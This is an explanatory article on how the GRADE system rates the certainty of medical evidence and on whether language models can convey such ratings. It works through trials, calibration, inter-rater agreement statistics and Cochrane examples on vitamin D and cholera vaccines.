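# Teaching language models to convey graded certainty about medical evidence

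## What it means to grade the certainty of medical evidence

Certainty of evidence is a judgement about how far a body of medical research can be relied on. Guideline panels, public agencies and research reviewers make that judgement with formal systems. The most widely used is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), under which reviewers rate the evidence for each outcome of a treatment as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer medical questions and summarise studies for doctors and patients. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether these models can reliably assign such ratings to clinical claims.

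Cochrane is an international organisation that appraises and combines medical research. Its review *Vitamin D for the management of asthma* (2016) found high-certainty evidence that vitamin D cut the rate of attacks needing steroid treatment by about 37 percent in people with mostly mild to moderate asthma. This could be shortened to "vitamin D prevents severe asthma attacks", but a doctor who hears only that cannot know whether it rests on several careful trials or one small, flawed study. The doctor learns from the full statement whom the researchers studied, what they counted and how far the reviewers trusted the result. If the rating had been very low, the doctor might reasonably have set vitamin D aside and spent the appointment on inhaler technique.

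### Trials, reviews and their numbers

A randomised trial assigns people to treatments by chance, for example to a vitamin or a dummy pill. The two groups should therefore resemble each other in age, severity of illness and everything else, including things nobody measured. If the groups later differ, the treatment is probably the reason. In a non-randomised study, patients or their doctors choose the treatment, and people who choose to take vitamins may differ from those who don't in ways that also affect their asthma.

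Before a trial starts, its investigators name a primary outcome, the main result they will use to judge the treatment. This discourages them from measuring twenty outcomes and reporting only the one that happened to look good. Investigators still find ways to make a disappointing result sound better, which is called spin.

Trial reports often give their results as a relative risk, which is the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the comparison group. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial in Ghana in which 24.5 of every 1,000 newborns who received vitamin A died, against 21.8 of every 1,000 who received placebo. The relative risk was 1.12, or a 12 percent higher risk with the vitamin, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.95 to 1.33. If a study were repeated many times, about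 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true value. This interval includes 1, which means no difference in risk, so the result is compatible with both a small benefit and a sizeable harm.

A systematic review finds, appraises and combines all the research on one question by a stated method. The 2016 vitamin D review drew its estimate for severe attacks from three trials with 680 participants in total, and one of the trials had only 22 children. The pooled rate ratio (like relative risk, but for the number of attacks over time) was 0.63, with an interval from 0.45 to 0.88. Reviews vary a good deal in quality. Kolaski, Logan and Ioannidis (2023), in *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews*, note that Cochrane reviews, which tend to do better on methodological checks, make up only about 15 percent of systematic reviews in biomedicine.

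A confidence interval accounts only for chance. If the trials were badly run or studied the wrong patients, or if unfavourable trials were never published, the true value may lie well outside the interval. Reviewers therefore also need a certainty rating, a separate judgement that takes these problems into account.

GRADE's earlier definition of certainty was confidence that the estimates of effect are correct. In *The GRADE Working Group clarifies the construct of certainty of evidence*, Hultcrantz, Rind and colleagues (2017) redefined it as the certainty that the true effect lies on one side of a chosen threshold or within a chosen range. They give the example of a hypothetical drug that prevents major strokes in 1.3 percent of patients, with an interval from 0.6 to 2.0 percent. If the drug is inexpensive and has no serious side effects, a panel might recommend it for any reduction above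 0.5 percent. The whole interval lies above that threshold, so certainty is high, provided the trials have no other serious problem. If the drug also causes heart attacks in 0.5 percent of patients, the panel might want a reduction in strokes of at least 1 percent. The interval includes values on both sides of this new threshold, so certainty drops to moderate even though the trial data are the same. A later guidance paper, *GRADE Certainty Ratings*, kept this definition but acknowledged that the 2017 scheme for classifying thresholds had confused some users.

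### Truth, certainty, recommendation and model confidence

The certainty of the evidence, which depends on the studies that exist so far, is easy to confuse with three other things. The truth of the claim is whether vitamin D actually prevents severe attacks. The strength of recommendation is how firmly a guideline advises doctors to act. When a language model supplies the answer, model confidence is the probability it gives, in words or numbers, that its answer is correct.

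A conclusion can be rated high certainty and still turn out to be wrong, as happened with vitamin D. In 2016, Cochrane found that vitamin D had a benefit and gave the evidence its top rating. Its 2023 update, *Does vitamin D reduce risk of severe asthma attacks*, covers 20 trials, 11 of them new. Among people who took vitamin D, 226 per 1,000 had at least one severe attack, compared with 219 per 1,000 on placebo. The rate ratio moved from 0.63 to 0.86, with an interval from 0.62 to 1.19, and the reviewers withdrew the claim of benefit. They rated this evidence high too.

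Both ratings could have been made carefully, since a true ratio of 0.8 would fall inside both intervals. AJMC's news report *Vitamin D does not reduce risk of asthma attacks, study finds* gave two other explanations: people with asthma may now get better treatment, or vitamin D deficiency may have become rarer. Either change could have shrunk the effect between the reviews. The newer rating still needs careful interpretation, because its interval for the rate of attacks allows for a 38 percent reduction, and "high certainty of no effect" means little until reviewers specify the range they would count as no effect.

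A related event, called a medical reversal, occurs when a randomised trial shows that an established practice is no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care. Herrera-Perez and colleagues reviewed 3,017 randomised trials from three leading journals and found 396 reversals, or 13 percent. Only 1,644 of the trials tested an established practice, and about one in four of these was a reversal. The rate was lower in cancer medicine. *The frequency of medical reversals* reports 64 reversals in oncology journals from 2009 to 2018, about 13 percent of the 495 trials of established practices. Investigators probably prefer to test practices they already doubt, so these rates are not the odds that any given treatment is useless.

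Some reversed practices did not have good evidence beforehand. National stroke guidelines recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs, despite a lack of trials in patients who had just had a stroke. In a large trial published in 2009, clots occurred in 10 percent of patients with stockings and 10.5 percent of those without, while adverse events were more common with stockings (5 percent against 1 percent). Tests for language models need to account for such cases. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, used 395 reversals as examples of claims with strong evidence that proved false, and graded the evidence before the reversal as "high" for nearly all of them, which is higher than the evidence warranted for a practice like the stockings.

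Recommendations can also differ when certainty is high. Hultcrantz and colleagues suppose that ticagrelor, a drug that prevents blood clots, saves about one life a year among 100 typical patients after a heart attack. A rich country may well decide to pay for it. In a poor country, the same money might save more lives elsewhere, so a panel there could accept that the drug works but recommend against it, highly certain that the benefit is too small to justify the cost. Some guidelines are less closely tied to evidence than this. According to Kolaski and colleagues, more than half of a sample of guidelines from 2017 and 2018 relied on evidence summaries that did not use even basic systematic methods.

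A model's confidence can differ from all of these. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, gave five models 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), stated 98.7 percent confidence on average but got only 49.8 percent right. A model can also be justifiably confident when the evidence is weak. For example, it can be 95 percent sure that the evidence for stockings after stroke was poor before 2009, or almost sure that a guideline makes only a weak recommendation. The danger comes when software prints "95%" beside an answer and a doctor mistakes the number for the strength of the research.

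*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) reports an experiment that measured both judgements together. Nazzal wrote 45 fictional cases in which a patient's memory problems pointed to Alzheimer-type disease, to depression, or equally to both, and presented each in three formats to gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. The model had to pick a diagnosis, state its confidence and indicate whether it needed more information. In all 27 runs with evenly balanced evidence, it asked for more information, yet its average confidence in the diagnosis it picked was between 64 and 71 percent, depending on the type of case. A reader who saw only the percentage would have thought the evidence favoured that diagnosis.

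### Calibration and its limits

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the statements prove right. If a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain on 100 days, it should rain on about 70 of them. Tahermazandarani and colleagues write the condition for a model as

P(ŷ = y | c = p) = p

where ŷ is the model's answer, y is the correct answer and c is the stated confidence. Among all answers to which the model gives confidence p, a fraction p should be correct. To measure departures from this, they sort the answers into ten bands by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. The result is the expected calibration error, and 0 is perfect.

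On the unmodified examination questions, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, had an average confidence of 80.9 percent, close to its accuracy of 82.8 percent, and a calibration error of 0.04. The older GPT-4o was overconfident, with 90.9 percent confidence and 78.4 percent accuracy. A model can also be underconfident on average but overconfident on some kinds of case. In Nazzal's cases that had a right answer, gpt-4.1-nano seemed underconfident overall, with 93.5 percent accuracy and 78.4 percent confidence. Yet when moderate signs of Alzheimer-type disease were mixed with signs of depression, its accuracy fell to 44.4 percent while its confidence was still 72.8 percent. This result comes from only nine runs, so the exact figures are unreliable, but conflicting evidence is common in clinics.

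Even perfect calibration on examination questions would not show that a model can report the strength of evidence. The equation doesn't refer to studies, and the correct answer, y, is whatever the examiners marked as correct. Examiners generally mark what the profession accepts, which before 2009 could have included the stockings. Suppose that a model answers 200 questions about treatments, always with 90 percent confidence, and gets 180 right. Its calibration is perfect. But if 100 of the questions concern treatments supported by large trials, the other 100 concern treatments based on custom, and the model gets 90 right in each group, its confidence gives no information about which treatments have good evidence.

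Tahermazandarani and colleagues also replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5, the best calibrated of the five models on the ordinary questions, chose that option only 19.2 percent of the time, about half as often as GPT-4o (38.2 percent). However, its average confidence fell to 69.1 percent, and it made the fewest high-confidence errors. The test is somewhat unfair, because a question can contain plenty of information and lack only the right option, and a student would also pick the nearest answer. Still, it shows that a model that is well calibrated on complete questions may not stay so when the correct option is removed. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) similarly argue in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* that examination scores reveal little about how well a model reasons over a patient's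 record.

Tayebi Arasteh used a more direct check, asking 22 open-weight models to grade the evidence behind clinical claims on a four-level scale. Among the models that gave usable answers, median accuracy was 22.2 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

Human grades are imperfectly calibrated, which limits what a model can gain by copying them. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans, 2015) compared what 208 experts expected of each grade with what happened as new studies appeared. The experts expected at least 86 percent of high-grade estimates to remain stable, but only 71 to 76 percent did (12 or 13 of 17). They expected no more than a third of estimates at the bottom of the scale to remain stable, but over half did. *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (2024) reports better results for the top grade.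 Across 150 Cochrane reviews with later updates, 27 of 29 high-certainty results (93 percent) kept both their direction and their statistical significance. The figures for moderate, low and very low certainty were 76, 65 and 75 percent, so stability did not fall consistently with the grade. The studies defined stability differently, and a stable estimate can still be wrong. On this evidence, a model that reproduced every human rating exactly would give readers a useful "high", but its "low" and "very low" would be weaker signs of instability than the words suggest.

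### From the trial report to the decision

A judgement of certainty passes through several stages before it affects a patient. Investigators write trial reports, and reviewers or a guideline panel gather them and rate the certainty of the evidence. A language model then makes a claim based on reports and ratings, either from its training or from documents that a user supplies. It may express the certainty of that claim with a formal label, a word such as "probably" or nothing at all. A clinician reads the claim and decides whether to treat.

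An error at one stage can pass unnoticed through the later ones. A model that had learned the 2016 vitamin D review but not the 2023 update could clearly report a benefit and accurately copy the review's high-certainty rating. The clinician could not tell from the answer that Cochrane had changed its conclusion.

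## How GRADE arrives at a rating

Reviewers reach a GRADE rating through a series of judgements. They fix a question and an outcome, choose the threshold or range they will rate, and set a starting level based on the studies' design. They then lower the rating for any of five reasons or, less often, raise it for any of three. Guidance on these steps is spread across many articles published over two decades. In 2025 some of GRADE's developers condensed the essentials into Core GRADE, a series of seven papers in the *BMJ*. A new official manual, the GRADE Book, is also replacing a handbook last fully updated in 2013, and Cochrane expected the replacement to be complete by the end of 2026. Ratings from different years may therefore follow somewhat different instructions.

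### The question and the threshold

*Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) breaks a question into four parts: population, intervention, comparison and outcome. One question in the Cochrane review *Oral killed cholera vaccines for preventing cholera* (Saif-Ur-Rahman, Mamun and colleagues, 2024) was whether two doses of the Shanchol vaccine prevent cholera. The population was people living where cholera is common, the comparison was a placebo or no vaccine, and the outcome was a case of cholera confirmed by stool culture. The reviewers rated the evidence separately for cases within one, two and five years, because the same trials can be good evidence about one outcome and weaker evidence about another.

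Reviewers next choose a threshold. If they are asking whether the treatment has any effect, the threshold is no difference. If they are asking whether the effect is large enough to matter, the threshold is the minimal important difference, which is the smallest change in an outcome that patients would regard as important. Reviewers set this difference in absolute terms because the same relative risk can correspond to very different absolute benefits. A relative risk of 0.5 spares 20 people in 100 when the risk without treatment is 40 percent, but only one in 100 when it is 2 percent.

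A review of corticosteroids for pneumonia found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients with the drugs, with an interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this result to show that the rating depends on the threshold, as it did for the hypothetical stroke drug. If the question is whether steroids reduce deaths at all, the whole interval shows a benefit and reviewers have no reason to rate down. The same is true if the minimal important difference is 5 deaths per 1,000. If it is 10 deaths per 1,000, the interval includes reductions too small to count as important, so reviewers rate down by one level.

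Reviewers cannot determine the right threshold from the data. Researchers have published minimal important differences for some patient-reported outcomes, such as pain. For other outcomes, a panel has to estimate one from the literature or from clinical experience. Reviewers who would rather leave such value judgements to guideline panels can use no difference as the threshold. But when the estimated effect is close to no difference, they are rating the claim that the treatment does little or nothing, which requires a minimal important difference.

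### The starting level

Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty and evidence from non-randomised studies at low, because statistical adjustment rarely removes every difference between treated and untreated patients. Reviewers then apply the reasons for rating down, each of which usually lowers the rating by one level.

*Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes one exception, for harms that almost never occur without the treatment. In a database of more than 97,000 people who had an outpatient colonoscopy, 0.85 per 1,000 were hospitalized with a perforated bowel within 30 days. Almost nobody develops a perforated bowel in a given month without a colonoscopy, so the study can provide high-certainty evidence of this harm without a comparison group.

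### Risk of bias

Raters check each trial report for safeguards against bias. They look at whether patients were assigned to treatments at random, whether the staff enrolling patients could foresee the next assignment, whether patients, clinicians and assessors knew which treatment each patient received, and how many results are missing. A missing safeguard matters more for some outcomes than for others. For example, an assessor who knows the treatment may score pain differently, but is very unlikely to misjudge whether a patient has died.

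Reviewers then classify each trial as being at low or high risk of bias, but no rule sets how many failed items make the risk high. Guyatt and colleagues cite one review that required one failed item, another that required two of seven, and a third that required three of eight. They think a threshold of one or two is reasonable and a higher one is questionable. The same trial could therefore be rated high risk in one review and low risk in another.

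Reviewers then consider how much each trial contributes to the pooled result. If trials at high risk of bias dominate, they usually rate down. The suggested cut-offs for this are at least 55 percent of the weight or more than 65 percent, so reviewers have another choice to make. If trials at low risk contribute a good share, reviewers compare the results of the two groups. If the results agree, they keep all the trials and do not rate down, since the flaws appear to have had little effect. If the results differ, they keep only the low-risk trials. In one review of steroids for pneumonia, the estimated reduction in hospital stay was 4.4 days in six high-risk trials and 1.0 day in three low-risk trials. The reviewers reported the 1.0-day estimate and did not rate down.

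Raters also consider the direction of the bias. In unblinded trials of primaquine, a malaria drug, doctors who knew a patient was taking it would have been quicker to blame it for symptoms. The trials still found no increase in side effects, so the flaw strengthens the conclusion that the drug does not cause many.

### Inconsistency

Inconsistency is unexplained variation between study results. For binary outcomes, such as death, raters compare relative effects, because absolute effects vary with how ill the patients were at the start. In *Core GRADE 3*, Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues (2025) ask raters to look at how far apart the estimates are, how much the confidence intervals overlap, and whether the estimates fall on the same side of the chosen threshold. Raters do not lower the certainty rating for inconsistency when there is only one study.

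Here too, the choice of threshold can determine whether a reviewer rates down. Thirteen trials tested injections of local anaesthetic around the knee after joint replacement, measuring pain on a 100-millimetre scale. Their estimates ranged from no reduction in pain to a reduction of 36 millimetres. All but one favoured the injections, so a reviewer asking whether the injections relieve pain at all would not rate down. A reviewer using a minimal important difference of 10 millimetres as the threshold would rate down, because five trials fell short of it and eight reached it.

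Before rating down, reviewers look for an explanation for the variation. They should have named a few possible explanations in advance, ideally no more than three, and predicted the direction of each (for example, that the treatment works better in older patients). If one proves credible, they split the evidence and rate each group separately. Deciding what is credible takes judgement. In a review of beta blockers for heart failure, trials in which the drugs slowed the heart more also showed larger reductions in deaths, and chance was an unlikely explanation (P = 0.006). But the reviewers had tested twelve hypotheses and were comparing different trials, not patients within a trial. Assessed with a formal checklist, the finding had moderate credibility.

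### Indirectness

*Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) covers indirectness, a mismatch between the question and the evidence. The trials may have enrolled different patients, used another version of the treatment or measured a laboratory result instead of the illness itself. The rater must judge whether the mismatch is likely to change the effect, which depends more on medical knowledge than on arithmetic.

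The cholera review contains a judgement of this kind. Shanchol's manufacturer had decided to stop making it by the end of 2023, and Saif-Ur-Rahman and colleagues found no eligible trials of its close relative, Euvichol. They considered it reasonable to apply the Shanchol results to Euvichol because the two vaccines produce comparable levels of antibodies that kill the bacteria. That is probably right, since Euvichol-Plus and Shanchol have the same formula. But antibody levels are only indirect evidence that a vaccine prevents cholera, so a stricter rater might have rated the claim about Euvichol lower than the one about Shanchol.

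### Imprecision

As in the pneumonia example, the basic rule is that reviewers rate down for imprecision if the confidence interval crosses the threshold. They consider going down two levels if the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm. In a review of lower steroid doses for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, the estimate was 21 fewer deaths per 1,000, but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more. With a minimal important difference of 10 per 1,000, Guyatt and colleagues go down two levels, to low. In closer cases, they suggest choosing the level by asking whether "likely" or "may" would be the fairer word for readers.

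Very large effects are unusual in randomised trials, and later trials often fail to reproduce them. So even if the interval clears the threshold, when a treatment appears to cut a risk by more than 40 percent (or perhaps 30), reviewers check whether the trials together had as many participants as one properly planned trial would need to detect a modest effect. They call this number the optimal information size. For a 25 percent reduction, with the usual 5 percent chance of a false positive and 20 percent chance of missing a real effect, it is about 4,000 people if one in ten untreated people has the outcome, and about 220,000 if only two in 1,000 do. The paper's flow chart also has a shortcut for large effects, which is to consider rating down two levels if the upper end of the interval for a relative risk is at least three times the lower end.

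### Publication bias

Raters must also guess at evidence missing from the published record. Guyatt and colleagues describe a study of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of these were published. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. A reviewer who read only the journals would have seen positive results in 48 of 51 trials.

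Reviewers rate down for publication bias if they know of unpublished trials large enough to change the result, and consider doing so if the trials are all small and mostly paid for by industry. With ten or more studies, they can draw a funnel plot, which sets each study's result against its precision. If small studies with unfavourable results are missing from the plot, investigators or journals may have left them unpublished. But small studies can also show larger effects because they were less careful, or because they delivered the treatment more faithfully. Because the evidence is often ambiguous, Core GRADE has two verdicts, "undetected" and "strongly suspected", and only the second lowers the rating.

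### Reasons for rating up

Evidence from non-randomised studies starts at low but can be rated higher if the studies are otherwise sound. A relative risk above 2 or below 0.5 may raise the rating one level, and one above 5 or below 0.2 may raise it two, because differences between the groups are unlikely to produce effects that large. In studies of sudden infant death, the odds of death were 4.46 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs (confidence interval 2.98 to 6.68). Guyatt and colleagues would raise this evidence one level, to moderate.

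A dose-response gradient, in which more of the treatment produces more of the effect, may also raise the rating by one level. Raters need to be careful, because something other than the treatment can produce the gradient. Several studies found that the more coffee people drank, the higher their risk of pancreatic cancer, but heavy coffee drinkers also smoked more, and smoking was the cause.

The third reason in Kolaski and colleagues' list is that the remaining differences between the groups would have made the effect look smaller. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, and these patients still survive more often than the others, the drug's true benefit is probably larger than the study shows. *Core GRADE 4* leaves this reason out and keeps only large effects and dose-response gradients.

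### Two ratings for one cholera vaccine

Trials in Kolkata and Dhaka each tested two doses of Shanchol. After one year, the pooled relative risk was 0.63 (interval 0.47 to 0.85), and Saif-Ur-Rahman and colleagues rated the evidence high. After two years, it was 0.36 (interval 0.16 to 0.81). The vaccine seemed to work better over the longer period, but they rated that evidence only moderate.

The reviewers give inconsistency as their reason, citing "unexplained heterogeneity of results", which they attribute to differences in the size of the effect. At one year, the relative risks were close, at 0.55 in Kolkata and 0.69 in Dhaka. At two years, they were 0.24 (interval 0.19 to 0.30) in Kolkata and 0.55 (interval 0.41 to 0.74) in Dhaka. These intervals do not overlap, and the vaccine prevented about three quarters of cases in Kolkata but under half in Dhaka.

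The review also reports I², the percentage of the variation between results that comes from real differences between studies and not from chance. Its formula is

I² = (Q − df) / Q × 100%

where Q measures how far the studies lie from their common average, allowing for the precision of each, and df is the number of studies minus one. If chance were the only cause of variation, Q would be about equal to df. With two studies, Q is the squared difference between their results divided by the sum of their squared standard errors, with relative risks converted to logarithms. The two-year logarithms are −1.43 and −0.60, and the standard errors are 0.11 and 0.15. So Q is 0.83² / (0.11² + 0.15²), or 19.9, and I² is 18.9 / 19.9, or 95 percent. At one year Q was only 0.56, less than df, and I² was zero.

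An I² of 95 percent means that chance almost certainly did not cause the gap between Kolkata and Dhaka, but it doesn't measure the size of the gap. If both trials had been much smaller, with the same relative risks but standard errors three times as large, I² would have been about 55 percent. Guyatt and colleagues therefore advise caution with the statistic. They offer only a loose guide, which is that inconsistency is seldom serious when I² is below 30 percent. I² was also 95 percent in the trials of knee injections, and they would ignore it if the question were whether the injections work at all.

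By that reasoning, the two-year cholera evidence could have stayed at high, because both trials show clear protection and neither interval comes near 1. But the reviewers, who worked from the 2013 handbook, defined high certainty as confidence that the true effect lies close to the estimate. The downgrade makes sense under that definition, because 0.36 is not close to the result in either city.

Either rating could be justified, depending on the minimal important difference chosen. Suppose that 2 in every 1,000 unvaccinated people catch cholera over two years. The vaccine would then prevent 1.5 cases per 1,000 at the Kolkata rate and 0.9 at the Dhaka rate. If a health ministry wanted to prevent at least 1 case per 1,000, only the Kolkata result would meet the threshold, and a rater would mark the evidence down for inconsistency. If 0.5 were enough, both results would meet it, and the rater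 would not mark the evidence down for inconsistency.

A rater who followed the rules mechanically might rate the evidence below moderate by marking it down for both inconsistency and imprecision. That would count the same disagreement between the two trials twice. The upper end of the pooled two-year interval is five times the lower end, which meets the shortcut for imprecision, but each trial is fairly precise on its own. The pooled interval is wide because the trials disagree and the reviewers used a statistical model that allows the true effect to vary between trials.

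The reviewers were not entirely consistent. For Dukoral, another oral vaccine, they pooled two Peruvian trials with relative risks of 0.14 and 0.39 and an I² of 96 percent, and rated the evidence high. One trial followed military volunteers for five months, while the other followed adults and children for two years and gave them a booster dose. Those differences may explain the gap between the results, but if so, the Core GRADE approach would be to rate the two situations separately. The review's only explanation for the high rating is that limitations in the trials' design or conduct did not affect the outcome. A model trained to reproduce these two ratings would have to learn that nearly the same I² lowers certainty for one vaccine and not for the other.

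The high rating at one year also involved a judgement. The Dhaka trial, which carried 61.5 percent of the weight, had no placebo, so people knew whether they had received the vaccine. The reviewers still judged the resulting risk of bias to be low. They noted the investigators' argument that results for another diarrhoeal disease, caused by *E. coli*, made bias an unlikely explanation, and they thought the lack of blinding was unlikely to affect how cases were measured. A stricter rater could have judged the trial to be at high risk of bias, and 61.5 percent lies between the two suggested cut-offs for rating down. However, people moved between vaccinated and unvaccinated areas during the trial, which would have made the vaccine look weaker than it was.

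By five years, only the Kolkata trial contributed data. Its relative risk was 0.20, and the reviewers rated the evidence high. The rating rose when half the evidence dropped out because a single trial has no other results to be inconsistent with.

### What the abstract leaves out

The abstract of the cholera review gives the pooled results and the ratings but omits most of what went into them.

| Judgement | What the rater needs | What the abstract gives |
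|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The risk without vaccination and the smallest reduction that matters | Relative risks and percentage reductions |
| Risk of bias | Concealment, blinding and missing data in each trial, and each trial's weight | The name of the assessment tool |
| Inconsistency | Each trial's result and interval, and any explanations planned in advance | The number of trials and the pooled result |
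| Indirectness | The people, setting, product and outcome in each trial | Countries, vaccines and a brief description of some participants |
| Imprecision | The number of cases and the interval in absolute terms | The number of participants and the relative interval |
| Publication bias | Funders, unpublished trials and the extent of the search | The databases and the restriction to English |

A language model given this abstract could copy the word "moderate" from it. If the ratings were removed, the model would have little basis for inferring them. The two-year effect looks stronger than the one-year effect, both intervals exclude 1, and both results come from two large trials. The only clue is that the two-year interval is oddly wide for 168,540 participants, which might lead a careful reader to suspect that the trials' results differ. The abstract does not mention that the Dhaka trial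 lacked a placebo.

The abstract of a single trial is even less suitable, because it cannot show whether other trials agree with it or remain unpublished. To produce a GRADE rating, a model needs the whole set of studies, an assessment of each and a stated threshold. Even the full cholera review gives each trial's relative risk, weight and number of participants, but not the number of people who caught cholera in each group. A model asked to rate the evidence against a minimal important difference would therefore also need the original trial reports.

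## How reliable human ratings are

Two reviewers who apply GRADE to the same trials can reach different ratings. How often they differ matters when testing a language model, because the answer key usually consists of human ratings.

### Kappa and its quirks

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of outcomes to which two raters give the same grade. Some of that agreement is luck, which kappa removes:

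κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. To find pₑ, researchers multiply the two raters' rates of using each grade and add the products. Suppose both raters give "high" to 10 percent of outcomes, "moderate" to 40 percent, "low" to 30 percent and "very low" to 20 percent. If they assigned grades at random at these rates, pₑ would be 0.1² + 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.30. If they agree on 60 percent of outcomes, kappa is (0.60 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.43. By a common convention, values up to 0.20 count as slight agreement, up to 0.40 as fair, up to 0.60 as moderate and up to 0.80 as substantial.

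This formula makes no distinction between a clash of high with very low and a clash of high with moderate. Weighted kappa takes the distance into account:

κw = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average number of levels between the two raters' grades, and Dₑ is the average expected by chance, which is 1 in this example. If every disagreement were by one level, Dₒ would be 0.40 and weighted kappa would be 0.60. If every disagreement were by two levels, weighted kappa would be 0.20. Some researchers square the distances, which would raise the 0.60 to 0.76, so weighted kappas from different papers may not be comparable.

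Kappa can also be low when nearly all raters give the same rating, as happened in the GRADE developers' first pilot. In *Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations* (Atkins, Briss and colleagues, 2005), 17 people graded the evidence on 12 clinical questions. One question was whether healthy women should take hormones after menopause to prevent heart disease. For each of its six outcomes, 11 of the 13 recorded ratings were high and two were moderate. Two raters picked at random would agree 72 percent of the time. But when nearly every rating is "high", chance alone produces 74 percent agreement, so kappa is about −0.08. Kappa measures whether raters can tell one item from another, and six outcomes with identical votes provide no evidence that they can.

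If one rater gives everything the same grade, kappa is zero whatever the other rater does. Some researchers therefore prefer AC1. Its chance term is the sum of π(1 − π) over all the grades, divided by one less than the number of grades, where π is the share of ratings at each grade. For the hormone question, chance agreement is then 9 percent and AC1 is 0.69. The same votes can look worse than random or substantially reliable, depending on the statistic. AC1 is never lower than the matching kappa, so a low AC1 suggests that the ratings are unreliable.

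### What the agreement studies found

In the 2005 pilot, kappa was 0.395 across 46 outcomes, even though the raters had an easier task than most reviewers. They received a profile of each body of evidence, with entries such as "no important inconsistency" already filled in, and only had to turn it into a grade. When they rated the evidence for each clinical question as a whole, kappa fell to 0.27.

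The raters then met and settled most of their differences, though not always in favour of the majority. In one case, national statistics showed 58 deaths from poisoning per 100,000 people a year on older antidepressants and 1 per 100,000 on newer ones. Thirteen of the 17 raters had rated this evidence low or very low, but after discussion the group chose moderate because the association was so strong. That final rating would have counted as wrong under an answer key based on the earlier majority vote.

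*From the Trenches* (Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues, 2012) tested GRADE under working conditions. Four experienced reviewers graded the evidence in three reviews from their Canadian research centre, with two reviewers assigned to each. They made 51 ratings on treatments for bronchiolitis (a chest infection in infants), 24 on torn shoulder tendons and 36 on pain relief after hip fracture. Agreement on the overall grade was moderate for bronchiolitis and slight for hip fracture.

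*Reliability Testing of the AHRQ EPC Approach* (Berkman, Lohr and colleagues, 2012) tested a close relative of GRADE used by the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US government body. In this system, the lowest grade is "insufficient" instead of "very low", and review teams may choose how to combine their separate judgements into a grade. Twenty-two experienced reviewers from ten organisations each graded ten bodies of evidence on drugs for depression and rheumatoid arthritis, then agreed on a joint answer with a colleague. Across all ten bodies of evidence, agreement (AC1) was 0.20 for individuals and 0.24 for pairs.

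The table shows both studies' results by reason for rating down. Percentages are simple agreement, used where a rater gave only one answer and the researchers did not calculate kappa. The AC1 columns cover evidence from randomised trials.

| Judgement | Hartling and colleagues: bronchiolitis (kappa) | Shoulder tendons (kappa) | Hip fracture (kappa) | Berkman and colleagues: individuals (AC1) | Pairs (AC1) |
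|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.41 | 33% | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Inconsistency | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Indirectness | 41% | 100% | 100% | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Imprecision | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Overall grade | 0.44 | 58% | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

Imprecision was hard to rate in both studies. The Canadian raters found it critical to set a threshold in advance, but many clinical fields have no accepted one. When nobody had pooled the trials, the raters also had no single confidence interval to compare with a threshold. England's guideline institute, NICE, also found imprecision hard to apply after adopting GRADE in 2007.

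The 0.67 for risk of bias overstates how reliable the ratings were. Berkman and colleagues had told their reviewers that every trial was of "fair" quality, so most reviewers wrote "medium". For non-randomised studies, where the reviewers had to decide how much the design should count against the evidence, AC1 was 0.11. The Canadian raters had a similar problem with cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time. They had scored these studies from 0 to 9 and had no rule for converting the scores into three levels of risk.

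Reviewers can agree on every component and still disagree on the grade. Eleven pairs of reviewers graded the evidence from five trials that compared nausea on two antidepressants. Five pairs made the same component judgements (medium risk of bias, consistent, direct and imprecise), but three of them graded the evidence moderate, one low and one insufficient. Standard GRADE leaves less room for this, since each reason for rating down normally lowers the grade by one level. But the Canadian raters found a similar problem at the bottom of the scale, where some thought that even one study was enough for a "low" and that "very low" was for outcomes with no evidence.

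Agreement was much better on the facts that go into a rating. In *A checklist designed to aid consistency and reproducibility of GRADE assessments* (Meader, King and colleagues, 2014), pairs of reviewers answered a list of questions about 29 published meta-analyses (reviews that pool trial results statistically). Six of the seven reviewers had no formal training or experience in GRADE. Weighted kappa was 1 for the size of I² and for whether the confidence interval included both benefit and harm. It was 0.50 for how far the trials' intervals overlapped and 0.25 for whether the trials had reported their outcomes selectively. Agreement was below chance on whether the trials' patients and treatments matched the review's question.

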